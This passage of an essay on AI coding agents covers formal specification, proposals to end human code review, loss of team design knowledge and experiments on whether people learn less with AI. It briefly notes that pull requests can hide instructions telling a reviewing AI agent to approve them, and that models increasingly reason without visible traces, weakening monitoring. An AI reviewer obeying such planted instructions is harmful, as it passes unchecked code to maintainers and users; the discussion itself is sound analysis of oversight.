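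The check doesn't provide understanding. A mathematician can be certain of the result without knowing which idea made the proof work, or whether that idea would help with another problem. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The 76,000-line version makes the argument more practical to study, but someone still has to study it.

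### Why most work has no exact statement to prove

Mathematicians agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis meant without having a proof of it. The theatre's developer, by contrast, starts with two sentences that leave dozens of choices open, so an agent has nothing precise to prove until someone settles the choices that matter.

Even simple specifications are easy to get wrong. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

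Some rules for the password reset are precise enough to prove, such as the rule that an expired reset code never changes a password. Once that is proved, the maintainer could read the rule and skip the code that enforces it. The rule that a reset changes only the account of the customer who asked is harder to make precise. When a couple shares an email address, the site can't tell from a request which of them sent it. Whoever writes the formal rule has to notice this and decide what should happen, perhaps by letting the customer choose an account. People can't settle such questions with a proof, but formal specification is useful partly because it forces them to consider the questions early.

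A proof about a program also rests on assumptions about the systems around it. The proof that expired codes don't work assumes that the server's clock is right and that the database returns what the site stored. Stating the specification and these assumptions precisely can be well worth the effort for code such as encryption, which has a clear purpose and serious consequences if it fails. For most features of a theatre's website, the specification might be as long as the code and just as hard to review.

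Even less of a report can be proved. A program can confirm that the figures in the season's sales report add up, but it can't prove whether higher prices caused the fall in sales. The manager has to judge that from the evidence.

### The case for ending mandatory human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus argues that people should stop reviewing routine changes because agents can now serve every purpose of review more cheaply, including finding faults, enforcing standards and explaining code to newcomers. He considers having agents write code and people review it a dead end, because people can't keep up and end up approving whatever looks right. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their time on review, and he argues that they catch fewer and fewer faults that agents would miss. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code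 for which a named person is legally responsible.

The best-supported claim is that people can't review everything agents produce. Most agent-written pull requests in public projects already have no visible human review, and many reviewers admit they can't keep up. Engineered Intelligence quotes figures from the company Faros on 10,000 developers, which show that teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests while review time rose by 91%.

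The claim about agents is weaker, because Monperrus presents no new measurements and lists a controlled comparison of agents and human reviewers as research still to be done. Without one, he writes, claims about which is better rest on "proxy evidence", and that includes his own claim. He also recognises that models from one family may share blind spots, and proposes requiring several different models to agree. This should help with faults that only some models overlook, but it won't help when the answer depends on a fact only the theatre's manager knows.

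Monperrus would replace human approval with a package of evidence, including test coverage, security scans and the agents' reasoning. Coverage measures how much of the code the tests run, so the theatre agent's tests could run every line of the password reset without giving two customers the same address. The reasoning is also becoming a weaker check, since the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. And someone who submits a pull request can hide instructions in it telling the reviewing agent to approve it. Monperrus says there is no complete defence against this. That is a serious problem for open-source projects, where he expects AI review to relieve overworked maintainers.

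On accountability, Monperrus replies that automated checks already block releases even though no named person is behind each verdict. The comparison is imperfect, because a check that wrongly blocks a change mostly causes delay, while a reviewer that wrongly approves one can expose customers' data. The Claude Code team's rule, "You land it, you own it", makes the person who merges a change responsible for it, but doesn't ensure that they knew enough about it to have prevented a fault.

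Monperrus also cites research at Microsoft which found that code review rarely catches deep bugs and is valuable mainly for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable. He uses it to argue that little would be lost if people stopped looking for bugs. But if spreading knowledge is the main benefit, an agent that finds more bugs doesn't replace it. Monperrus suggests that agents could explain the code on demand, and that teams could share the remaining knowledge through design discussions, mentoring and pair programming. The developer ezyang (2025) would instead keep review and change its purpose. He points out that language models have no memory and must rediscover the system on every run, so the people on a team have to maintain a shared vision of what the system should do. His ideal is reviewing code from long-time senior teammates, because he can trust their low-level decisions while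 he concentrates on the bigger picture and updates his own mental model of the system.

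## Losing knowledge of how a system is designed

A team that leaves review to tests and AI reviewers also learns less about its own system. This knowledge is separate from general programming skill. The theatre's developer can lose track of how the website works and still be a good programmer. Even an excellent programmer who is new to the site won't know why it stores data the way it does.

### Naur's theory of a program

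Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main result of programming is the knowledge programmers gain, and that the code and documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of the word. Someone who has a theory can do the work well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program knows what each part corresponds to in the outside world and why it is written the way it is. She can also see how a new requirement resembles something the program already does, and so where it belongs.

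Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The group that wrote it gave a second group the annotated code, long design documents and personal advice to help them extend it to a slightly larger language. In several major cases, the second group proposed patches that ignored facilities already in the design, although the documents discussed them at length. The first group spotted this at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers eventually took over the compiler without the first group's advice. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it useless.

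These are anecdotes from Naur's own experience or from people Naur knew. They show that good documents can fail to convey a design to capable, motivated readers. Naur also made the stronger claim that nobody could ever write such a theory down. That claim rests on a philosophical argument about how people recognise similarities, and the anecdotes can't prove it.

In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. The program may keep running for years, and people notice that it is dead only when it needs a change and nobody understands it well enough to change it intelligently.

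### How agents interrupt it

With an agent, a team can release a program whose design nobody ever understood. A developer who builds the password reset by hand has to decide whether to store reset codes by email address or by account number, and she learns something about the customer table by comparing the two. If the agent decides, she sees only the result in the diff, without the alternatives or the reasons.

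Developers now make fewer of these choices by hand. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart. They found that 82% reported spending less time writing code, as part of a broader shift from creating code to verifying it.

Once nobody on a team understands the code, the team may be tempted to let an agent maintain it too. According to *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), some teams knowingly put off understanding code as long as it worked. When it failed, one developer gave the bug to an AI to analyse and fix, then reran the tests. The program keeps working, but the developer learns little from the failure and depends more on the agent next time.

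Suppose the theatre's reset codes stay in a table organised by email address. Over the next six months, agents add gift vouchers and season-ticket renewals, and store both by email address because the existing code does. The manager then asks for a page where customers can change their email address. When a customer uses it, her vouchers and renewal disappear from her account. The developer has to rebuild three tables and repair live data, which might take three days, while organising the first table by account number would have taken a minute.

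She also has to find out whether anyone had a reason for using email addresses. Some people buy vouchers without opening an account, so the site has only their email address. If she moves every table to account numbers, these people lose their vouchers. She can ask an agent for the original reason, but unless someone saved the earlier session, it can only infer one from the code. It could plausibly answer that all three tables use addresses because guests have no account, which can't be right for the reset codes because guests have no password to reset.

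### Comprehension debt and cognitive debt

Two names for this problem have spread quickly, both modelled on "technical debt", Ward Cunningham's 1992 term for the extra work that releasing immature code causes later. One is "comprehension debt", which *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) defines as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any human understands. *The real problem with AI coding* (Sanglé-Ferrière, 2025) credits the programmer Jason Gorman with coining the term.

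*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) defines "cognitive debt" as the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system, and uses "intent debt" for goals and reasons that nobody wrote down. Kosmyna and colleagues had earlier used "cognitive debt" differently, in a study of essay writing in which people who used ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity in brain recordings and felt the least ownership of their text. The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey then applied the term to teams, and her February 2026 blog post made it widely known.

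Storey gives the example of a student team that was building a product with AI. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking unexpected things. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

The comparison with debt works in some ways. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (2025) describes the principal of technical debt as the work needed to clean up the code, and the interest as the extra effort every change takes until that work is done. For comprehension debt, the principal would be the time needed to learn how the code works, and the interest would be the slower repairs and wrong guesses until someone learns it.

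Skipping an explanation can also be sensible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skipping it saves two hours now and that working it out later would take six. Skipping it then saves time on average if the chance that anyone will need it is below one in three. threedots.tech's *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it* gives a first-hand account of reading generated code carefully when an outage would be serious, but often not reviewing the code for how pages look.

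The comparison with debt fails in other ways. Unlike a borrower, who knows how much she owes, a team may not know which parts of its system nobody understands. *Agents and Acquiring Debt*, an opinion piece, argues that developers at their best took on technical debt knowingly, while agents create it without pointing it out. Understanding also fades without any borrowing, because people forget and change jobs. And while a borrower who throws away what she bought still owes the money, a team that deletes a feature no longer has to understand it.

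*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive debt more practically, as the gap between what a team understands and what its work requires it to understand. By this definition, a team has no cognitive debt for code it never needs to change, explain or repair. The definition also suggests measuring the gap by giving people real tasks and seeing whether they know enough to do them.

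### What people understand of code they made with AI

In *More Code, Less Understanding?* (*IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, 2026), Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues tested 69 people: 47 students, 14 professional developers and eight researchers. Each participant did two programming tasks of up to 75 minutes, one with AI tools and one without. One task was to write a program from scratch and the other was to change an existing one. The team varied the order and which task was done with AI. After each task, a language model wrote questions about the participant's own code, and the team removed trivial and meaningless ones, leaving an average of 7.6 per task. Participants could look at their code while answering.

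The median participant completed 84% of the task with AI and 35% without it, but answered 87.5% of the questions correctly with AI and 100% without. After adjustment for the task, experience and other factors, the estimated drop in correct answers was about six percentage points, with a confidence interval from one to 11. Many people who worked without AI answered everything correctly, so the questions may have been too easy to show the full difference. The drop was far larger on one task, writing a set of tests from scratch, but only 12 students did it. Their average scores were 55% with AI and 93% without.

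People who used AI finished more than twice as much as people who didn't, so they could probably explain more working code in total. They also had more code that they couldn't explain.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) measured how well 35 people understood code by asking them to find errors planted in it. Each person wrote one short piece of code by hand and another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third task. The researchers then planted four errors in each piece the person had produced and five in a ready-made solution to the third task.

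| Code | Errors found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with a chatbot | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People who worked with the chatbot still understood the code much better than they understood unfamiliar code. They also saved about ten minutes of programming and spent only an extra half-minute looking for errors. But each task was a single short function, and several participants expected the gap to grow with the size of the program. One called it "a problem for my future self" to check generated code only by its tests.

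The loss may be larger with agents, which edit the code directly. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. Half used an agent, and the others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but did substantially worse on questions about their own code, which they had to answer mostly from memory. Both groups then extended their games without the agent. The agent users did only slightly better at this, and did worse after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each first version.

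Some people can get code working without understanding it well. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) tested people changing existing code with GitHub Copilot. The participant with the best result passed all 13 tests but scored only 5 out of 13 on comprehension.

Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI, although participants who let the AI direct their work struggled to explain the code or apply what they had learned. Overall, the evidence is fairly good that people understand code less well just after producing it with AI. The evidence is weak on how much understanding they lose in large systems, because these studies used small tasks, mostly student participants, and models that are now old, and none followed up six months later.

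### Whether the code becomes harder to change

Loss of understanding matters most when someone has to change the code. In an experiment by Borg (2025), developers built a feature with or without AI, and other developers later extended it. AI reduced the median time to build the feature by 30.7%, and the study found no warning signs that the code was harder to maintain. This is reassuring about the code, but it doesn't test Naur's argument, because the developers who extended the code were new to it in both groups and had no earlier knowledge of its design to lose.

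Data from real projects are less reassuring but harder to interpret. LeadDev reports figures from GitClear, which sells tools for measuring code. Since 2023, changes to code that nobody had touched for over a year have fallen by 74%, and new code calls existing functions 35% less. This could be because people and agents avoid old code they don't understand, or because teams are mostly building new products.

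InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a survey that found agents had moved the main bottleneck from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. Undo paid for the survey and benefits from that conclusion because it works on AI tools for finding the causes of software failures.

Practitioners' accounts are more vivid but mostly opinion. Among the 76 sources that Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed, one author says a ten-minute repair becomes "a four-hour forensic investigation" when nobody understands the system. Others describe engineers who avoid parts of the code they no longer trust. Tavantzis and colleagues did not estimate how common these problems are, and people who have had them are more likely to write about them.

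### Whether anyone needs to know the design

Developers who worry less about all this point out that in large teams nobody ever understood the whole system. Storey agrees, and says that a team only needs enough shared understanding to make changes safely. But coverage can fall quickly when everyone knows a little less. Suppose five developers each understand 40% of a system's parts, chosen at random. Nobody understands a given part with probability

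0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

so about 8% of the parts have no one who knows them. If each developer's share halves to 20%, the figure rises to 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Real teams divide up their systems more sensibly than this. They can also decide which parts always need someone who knows them. The Claude Code team's lack of a complete mental model matters much less if somebody still knows each critical part.

Agents can also explain code on demand. Current models can read a large program, trace what it does and test their explanation by running it. By Ryle's standard, an agent that makes good changes and can justify them has a theory of the program, at least until the session ends, although Naur thought only people could have one. This is a good reason to doubt that every team must remember the details. But reading and running the code can't supply information that isn't in it, such as why the theatre stores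 vouchers by email address.

An explanation may also teach people less than they expect. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people answered four questions about pieces of code and averaged 3.22 correct with AI help and 3.23 without it. Their reaction times on a measure of mental workload were 11.2% longer with AI. Scores were high in both groups, so the code may have been too easy for help to matter.

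Agents can quickly rewrite code that nobody understands, but the team may end up with cleaner code that it understands no better. Naur advised a new team to discard a dead program and solve the problem afresh, because building a theory to fit someone else's code is slow and frustrating. But the benefit came from people solving the problem themselves. The theatre's agent could replace all three tables in minutes, but someone would still have to know about the guests with vouchers and move their data correctly.

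How much it matters to lose design knowledge depends mainly on whether people who know a system's design still get better results from agents than people who don't. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same unexpected changes and failures to handle on systems that have been in use for at least six months. One group would have worked on the system from the start, and the other would be equally skilled newcomers. Both would use current agents. If the newcomers did as well, and their systems had no more faults than the other group's in the following months, teams could worry much less about losing design knowledge. If the newcomers did worse, a second comparison could test whether good written records close the gap.

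### Recording and explaining decisions

The simplest remedy is a design record, a short note recording a decision and the reasons for it. For the theatre, two sentences would be enough: "Store reset codes by account number, because some couples share an email address. Store vouchers by email address, because guests have no account." Storey recommends writing such notes when the team makes the decision, since the reasons may be impossible to recover later. Agents can read the notes too, but somebody has to keep them up to date, because agents often follow outdated instructions even when the code contradicts them.

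Many practitioners also recommend a comprehension gate, a rule that someone must be able to explain a change before merging it. One source in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues describes an agent that quizzes developers about generated code and blocks the change until they can explain it. A developer might pass by repeating the agent's summary. It would be harder to fake an answer to a question that requires a prediction, such as "What happens to an unused reset link if the customer changes her email address?"

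Other suggestions are more about presentation. Willison (2026) passed on a tip to ask the model for two versions of a plan, a technical one for the model to use and an essay that builds the developer's intuition. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a prototype that guides people through a system along a path linking users' needs, design decisions, code and tests. AI suggests stops on the tour and flags outdated ones, but people decide what matters and check the links.

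There is very little evidence on which of these remedies work. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) says that no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom. The closest thing to a test is an exploratory result from Balepur and colleagues. The seven students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time scored 78% on comprehension, compared with 62% for the six who let edits through automatically. These groups are very small, and the first group also knew more about web programming at the start.

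## Whether people learn less when AI does the task

Programmers have mostly learned to write programs, find bugs and judge designs by doing the work that agents now do. Whether newcomers still gain these skills is a separate question from whether experts lose them through disuse. Experiments on newcomers have produced conflicting results.

### Testing people without the tool

A company that wants to know whether its trainees learn less with AI can randomly assign half of them to practise with it and half to practise without it, then give everyone the same test without AI. Learning is the change in a trainee's unaided ability from before the practice to after it. Random assignment makes the two groups' starting ability about equal on average, so a difference in test scores is evidence of how AI affected learning. If trainees chose for themselves, the keener ones might avoid AI and score higher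 because they were keener.

The company can't use trainees' practice work to judge how much they have learned, because the AI helped produce it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a trial in school mathematics that shows the problem. According to PsyPost, the trial took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 pupils and four 90-minute sessions. Pupils who practised with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17% worse in an exam that they sat without it. Another group used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers. They did 127% better on practice problems than pupils without AI, and about as well in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have concluded that both groups with AI were learning faster than the pupils without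 it.

Essay writing shows a similar gap. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes an experiment by Yizhou Fan and colleagues with 117 people. Those who used ChatGPT wrote better essays, but the researchers found no difference in how much people learned or how well they could apply it to something new. Session records also showed that ChatGPT users checked their own progress less.

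A lower score in such a test means people learned less than they would have without AI, though they may still have learned a good deal.

### A new library in 35 minutes

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the trial closest to a programmer's daily work. The 52 participants used Python every week and had tried AI coding assistants, and more than half had been programming for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once.

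Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and writing a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which saw their code and could write the full solution on request. All participants could search the web. They then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as 17%. That figure is a difference in percentage points, since Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group's score was therefore about a quarter lower than the other group's. (The 4.15 points come to about 15 percentage points.) The effect was 0.74 standard deviations, but its size is uncertain because the study had so few participants. A common approximation gives a 95%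 confidence interval of about 0.2 to 1.3.

People with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one) and had to work out the causes themselves. Many of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, which the quiz tested. The explanation is plausible, but Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned to compare question types.

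They also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
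| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it debug or check their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 33%. This doesn't show that AI is harmless to people who ask for explanations, because participants chose these patterns themselves, and those who asked about concepts may have been better learners to begin with. For example, if the first group would have scored 80% without AI and the second 54% (invented numbers that average 67%), AI would have lowered their scores by 11 and 21 points.

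Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the score. Requiring trainees to retype generated code would probably waste their time.

### Students who learned more

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Only one of the two groups could use AI. Everyone then took a five-question test without any resources. About a week later, they took a ten-question test and wrote a second essay, also unaided.

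Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than students without it, who averaged 56.3%. That difference is 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. After a week the advantage was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, and the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.068). About a third of the students with access never used the ChatGPT account they were given, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

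Cheating may explain some of the first result. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the immediate test, and when Contractor and Reyes excluded everyone who admitted to this, the effect fell to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so cheating didn't affect that result, though it is smaller and less certain. The essay results differ more between versions. In the October version, the AI group's unaided essays were 0.24 standard deviations better (p = 0.083), whereas the July version reported little change in essay quality.

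Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other trials in which students worked with or without AI and then took an unaided test. In these trials too, students who had used AI scored higher on average, by 0.19 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). The pool includes Bastani and colleagues' trial but not Shen and Tamkin's, because it excludes working professionals and general online participants.

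### Fractions and logic puzzles

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online trials with 1,222 people in total, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems with or without a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Those who had used AI solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

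This comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. That removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept those whose assistant had answered for them. The second trial instead excluded people based on a test taken beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, or 0.20 standard deviations, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The harm to performance is therefore fairly well supported but small, and the evidence that people give up sooner is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

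In that second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. People who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The 37 people who had access but said they hadn't used it solved 89%. They had practiced in almost the same way as the group without AI, yet they scored 12 points higher. So scores can differ a great deal between people who choose to use a tool in different ways, for reasons unrelated to the tool, even though Liu and colleagues found no significant differences between these groups on the test beforehand.

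Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied how tempting the AI's help was. The 124 participants did puzzles in which they used a set of clues to put six objects in order. During a 20-minute middle phase, one group had no help. The other two groups could ask a simulated AI, which was always right, to reveal the position of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request took off 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other.

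People asked for help about twice as often when it was cheap (6.7 requests on average, compared with 3.3 when it was expensive). In the final phase, without help, all three groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had help and 87 for the expensive-help group. Making help slightly more expensive may have been enough to prevent this harm, though the groups were small and the difference in overall improvement was only suggestive.

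The number of requests for help didn't predict how much a person improved, once the researchers had accounted for starting ability and independent effort. The share of time people spent working on a puzzle before asking did predict improvement. Participants also chose this share themselves. Results from the middle phase overstated how well people who had used help would later do on their own.

### Answers or explanations

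Contractor and Reyes explain how one tool can both help and harm with a small model. A student learns from reading and from writing. AI can explain the material, so that reading teaches more, and it can also write the essay, so that the student no longer has to write well to get a good result. In the simplest version, where knowing more doesn't improve the essay, the change in knowledge is

ΔK = μk[(a + t)² − a²] − μqbm

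Here k is how much the student values knowledge, and q is how much the student values a good essay. The student learns a from each unit of effort spent reading and b from each unit spent writing, and t is what AI explanations add to reading. m is 1 if AI writes the essay and 0 if it doesn't, and μ is larger for students who find effort easier. The first part is the gain from explanations. It contains squares because a student who learns more from reading also chooses to read more. The second part is what the student would have learned by trying to write a good essay.

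As an illustration, if t is 0.25 and all the other quantities are 1, a student who uses AI only for explanations gains 0.56, and one who also has it write the essay loses 0.44. A class of such students learns more on average if fewer than 56% of them have AI write the essay, and less if more do. Two experiments with the same tool could therefore produce opposite results because people used it differently.

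The experiments did differ in how participants used AI. Among Contractor and Reyes's AI users, 61% used it only to support their own work and 9% used it only to do the work for them. Among Liu and colleagues' participants, 61% mainly asked for answers. The 9% are only about six students, but their results fit the model. Their first essays were 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but a week later, when they wrote without AI, they had no advantage.

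Researchers have to assign the type of help at random to find out whether it matters in itself. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that did so with the same AI tool, either by giving it different instructions or by guiding learners to use it to understand the material. Four of them raised later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations compared with ordinary use. Of the other two, one tested a programming tutor that gave structured support and the other gave language learners written advice. Neither made a difference to test scores. These experiments are much better evidence than studies in which people chose how to use AI, and they support giving explanations and hints rather than finished answers. Advice alone, however, may not change what people learn.

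AI can also leave the work to the learner and only comment on it. Fan describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. But more effort for the learner isn't always better. In another trial, students given direct suggestions had almost three times the odds of revising their work as students given only prompts to reflect. Beginners often didn't know what to do with the prompts.

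### Which differences explain the conflict

| Trial | Practice | Help | Delay before the test | Effect on unaided results, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New programming library | Up to 35 minutes | Answers or explanations, as people chose | None | −0.74 |
| Unfamiliar science or technology topic | Up to 35 minutes | Answers or explanations, as people chose | None; one week | +0.28; +0.21 |
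| Fractions, second trial | About 15 minutes in all | Answers or explanations, as people chose | None | −0.20 |
| School mathematics, ordinary chat | Four 90-minute sessions | Answers or explanations, as pupils chose | After the practice | −0.19 |
| School mathematics, tutor version | Four 90-minute sessions | Hints without answers | After the practice | −0.01 |
| Logic puzzles | 20 minutes | Part of the answer, for a price | A short break | Same accuracy, but slower after cheap help |

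The length of practice and the delay before the test can't explain the sharpest disagreement, because the first two trials used the same time limit and both tested people straight afterwards. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 analysis that pools earlier studies, also found no significant differences by length, type of task or version of the model, but such comparisons between groups of studies can easily miss real differences.

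The subject being learned explains at most part of the difference in results. Someone learning Trio has to write code that runs, and gets less practice when the assistant writes it. Someone learning about CRISPR for a test mostly has to understand and remember, and an explanation helps with both. But people learning to program don't always do worse with AI. In three of the 14 pooled trials, students learned to program, and the immediate effects ranged from −0.07 to +0.42. One of these trials, with beginners aged 10 to 17, found almost no difference immediately and a possible advantage for AI after a week.

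Incentives may matter more. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and gave them lottery tickets for correct test answers and good essays. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and asked people to finish as fast as they could. Liu and colleagues told participants that their pay didn't depend on correct answers. In the model, people who care more about knowing something and less about the finished product gain more from AI and are less likely to let it do the work. No experiment in the table varied incentives, so this is a guess. If it is right, a trainee with a deadline is closer to Shen and Tamkin's participants than to the students.

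Students in the Middlebury experiment also had little reason to stop early. With or without AI, they spent about 33 minutes on the task, and those with AI moved some of that time from writing to reading. At home or at work, people can spend the saved time on something else. A large observational study suggests that this affects how much they learn. Strömberg, Lei and Wu followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils over 30 months, according to PPC Land. Six months after pupils first used AI, their homework scores had risen by 18%, their time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, and their closed-book exam scores had fallen by 20%, according to The Decoder. The loss was concentrated among pupils who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as other pupils scored about the same.

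The full effect on entrance exams took about two years to appear, much longer than any of the trials lasted. But pupils weren't assigned AI at random, and they reported from memory when they had started using it. The estimate is valid only if users and non-users would otherwise have progressed alike. They might not have, because a pupil who had begun to lose interest in school might both turn to AI and do worse in exams.

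### Practising with AI for years

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao distinguishes practice in which AI solves the problem for the user from practice in which it explains, hints and checks while the user does the work. Both can produce the same accepted solution.

Codeforces doesn't record AI use, so Yao inferred it from how people practised. Users had a stronger "AI-prompt signature" if they solved more problems at the first attempt, made fewer attempts per problem and resubmitted in quick succession less often. Some of these users had also competed in the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics, two elite competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person.

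Among users who hadn't appeared in either competition, a signature one standard deviation stronger was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, roughly 6% of the average gain. Among those who had, the association was smaller and not statistically significant. At the collegiate contest, people who had started in the AI era and then moved further towards the signature were in teams that scored somewhat higher without AI (p = 0.055). Yao interprets this as the qualifying rounds selecting people who add AI to their practice and keeping out those who let it replace practice.

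The interpretation fits the experiments, but the signature is ambiguous, because a programmer who improves will also solve more problems at the first attempt and need fewer corrections, with or without AI. Improvement alone could explain the positive result among contestants. It also makes the negative result among ordinary users harder to dismiss, because better programmers should gain rating points. But Codeforces contests are unsupervised, so some ratings may include help from AI, and practice did not clearly shift when GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT came out. An association of 6% is also too small to suggest a collapse in learning.

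### What nobody has tested yet

Fan compares trials like these with AI companies' usage records, which cover millions of conversations. In one set of 574,740 student conversations with Claude, about 47% were direct requests for a result with little further engagement. Such records don't show whether the students could later do the work alone. Trials can show that, but they include at most about a thousand people each, and they randomise the tool or its instructions while users still decide how much of the thinking to do. Fan concludes that no study so far supports a claim of harm or benefit across a whole population, and proposes linking usage records, with users' consent, to later unaided tests, and randomising whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback.

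The evidence has further gaps when applied to supervising agents. Most of the trials lasted from 15 minutes to a few weeks, while programmers take years to learn their trade. Yao describes one of the longest trials with professionals, a three-month experiment on patent lawyers. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than colleagues who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but their results were more often either poor or good, perhaps because some learned from the AI's drafts and others merely accepted them. An average effect of zero can therefore hide the fact that some trainees are falling behind.

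The tests also rarely cover the work that supervisors of agents do. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions come closest, and the AI group did worst on those. But their quiz didn't involve writing code, designing a system or reviewing a large change, and they studied a chat assistant, not an agent. They expect agents to harm learning more, because an agent requires even less of its user. In the earlier experiment where students built web games, those with an agent understood their own code less well than those with a limited chatbot, which partly supports their prediction.

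Newcomers seem aware of the problem. In *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil, who said they mainly used AI for work they could check. One used it only for things she already knew how to do, since otherwise she couldn't tell whether the result was right. This rule is sensible, but following it takes knowledge that people have to gain first. Bastos and Ribeiro argue that shallow learning with AI makes it harder to develop the critical judgement that employers now ask of juniors. Their evidence is what newcomers said they believe, which can't show how much judgement they have.

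To test this directly, researchers could ask trainees to review the theatre's password reset after a year of working with agents under different rules about who does what. The trainees would need to find the fault with shared addresses without AI, then choose whether to store the codes by email address or by account number, and say what each choice would make difficult later.

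## Whether experts lose skills, and which skills supervision needs

The theatre's developer learned to program before coding agents existed. Her risk is losing skills she already has, and the argument that this would weaken supervision has four steps:

1. Supervising an agent takes certain skills.
2. People keep those skills by doing the work themselves.
3. Agents take over that work.
4. So the people who supervise agents gradually get worse at it.

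Anthropic (2025) describes a "paradox of supervision" in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, a study of its own staff. Using Claude well requires supervision, which requires the coding skills that heavy use of Claude may wear away. Bainbridge made the same argument about plant operators.

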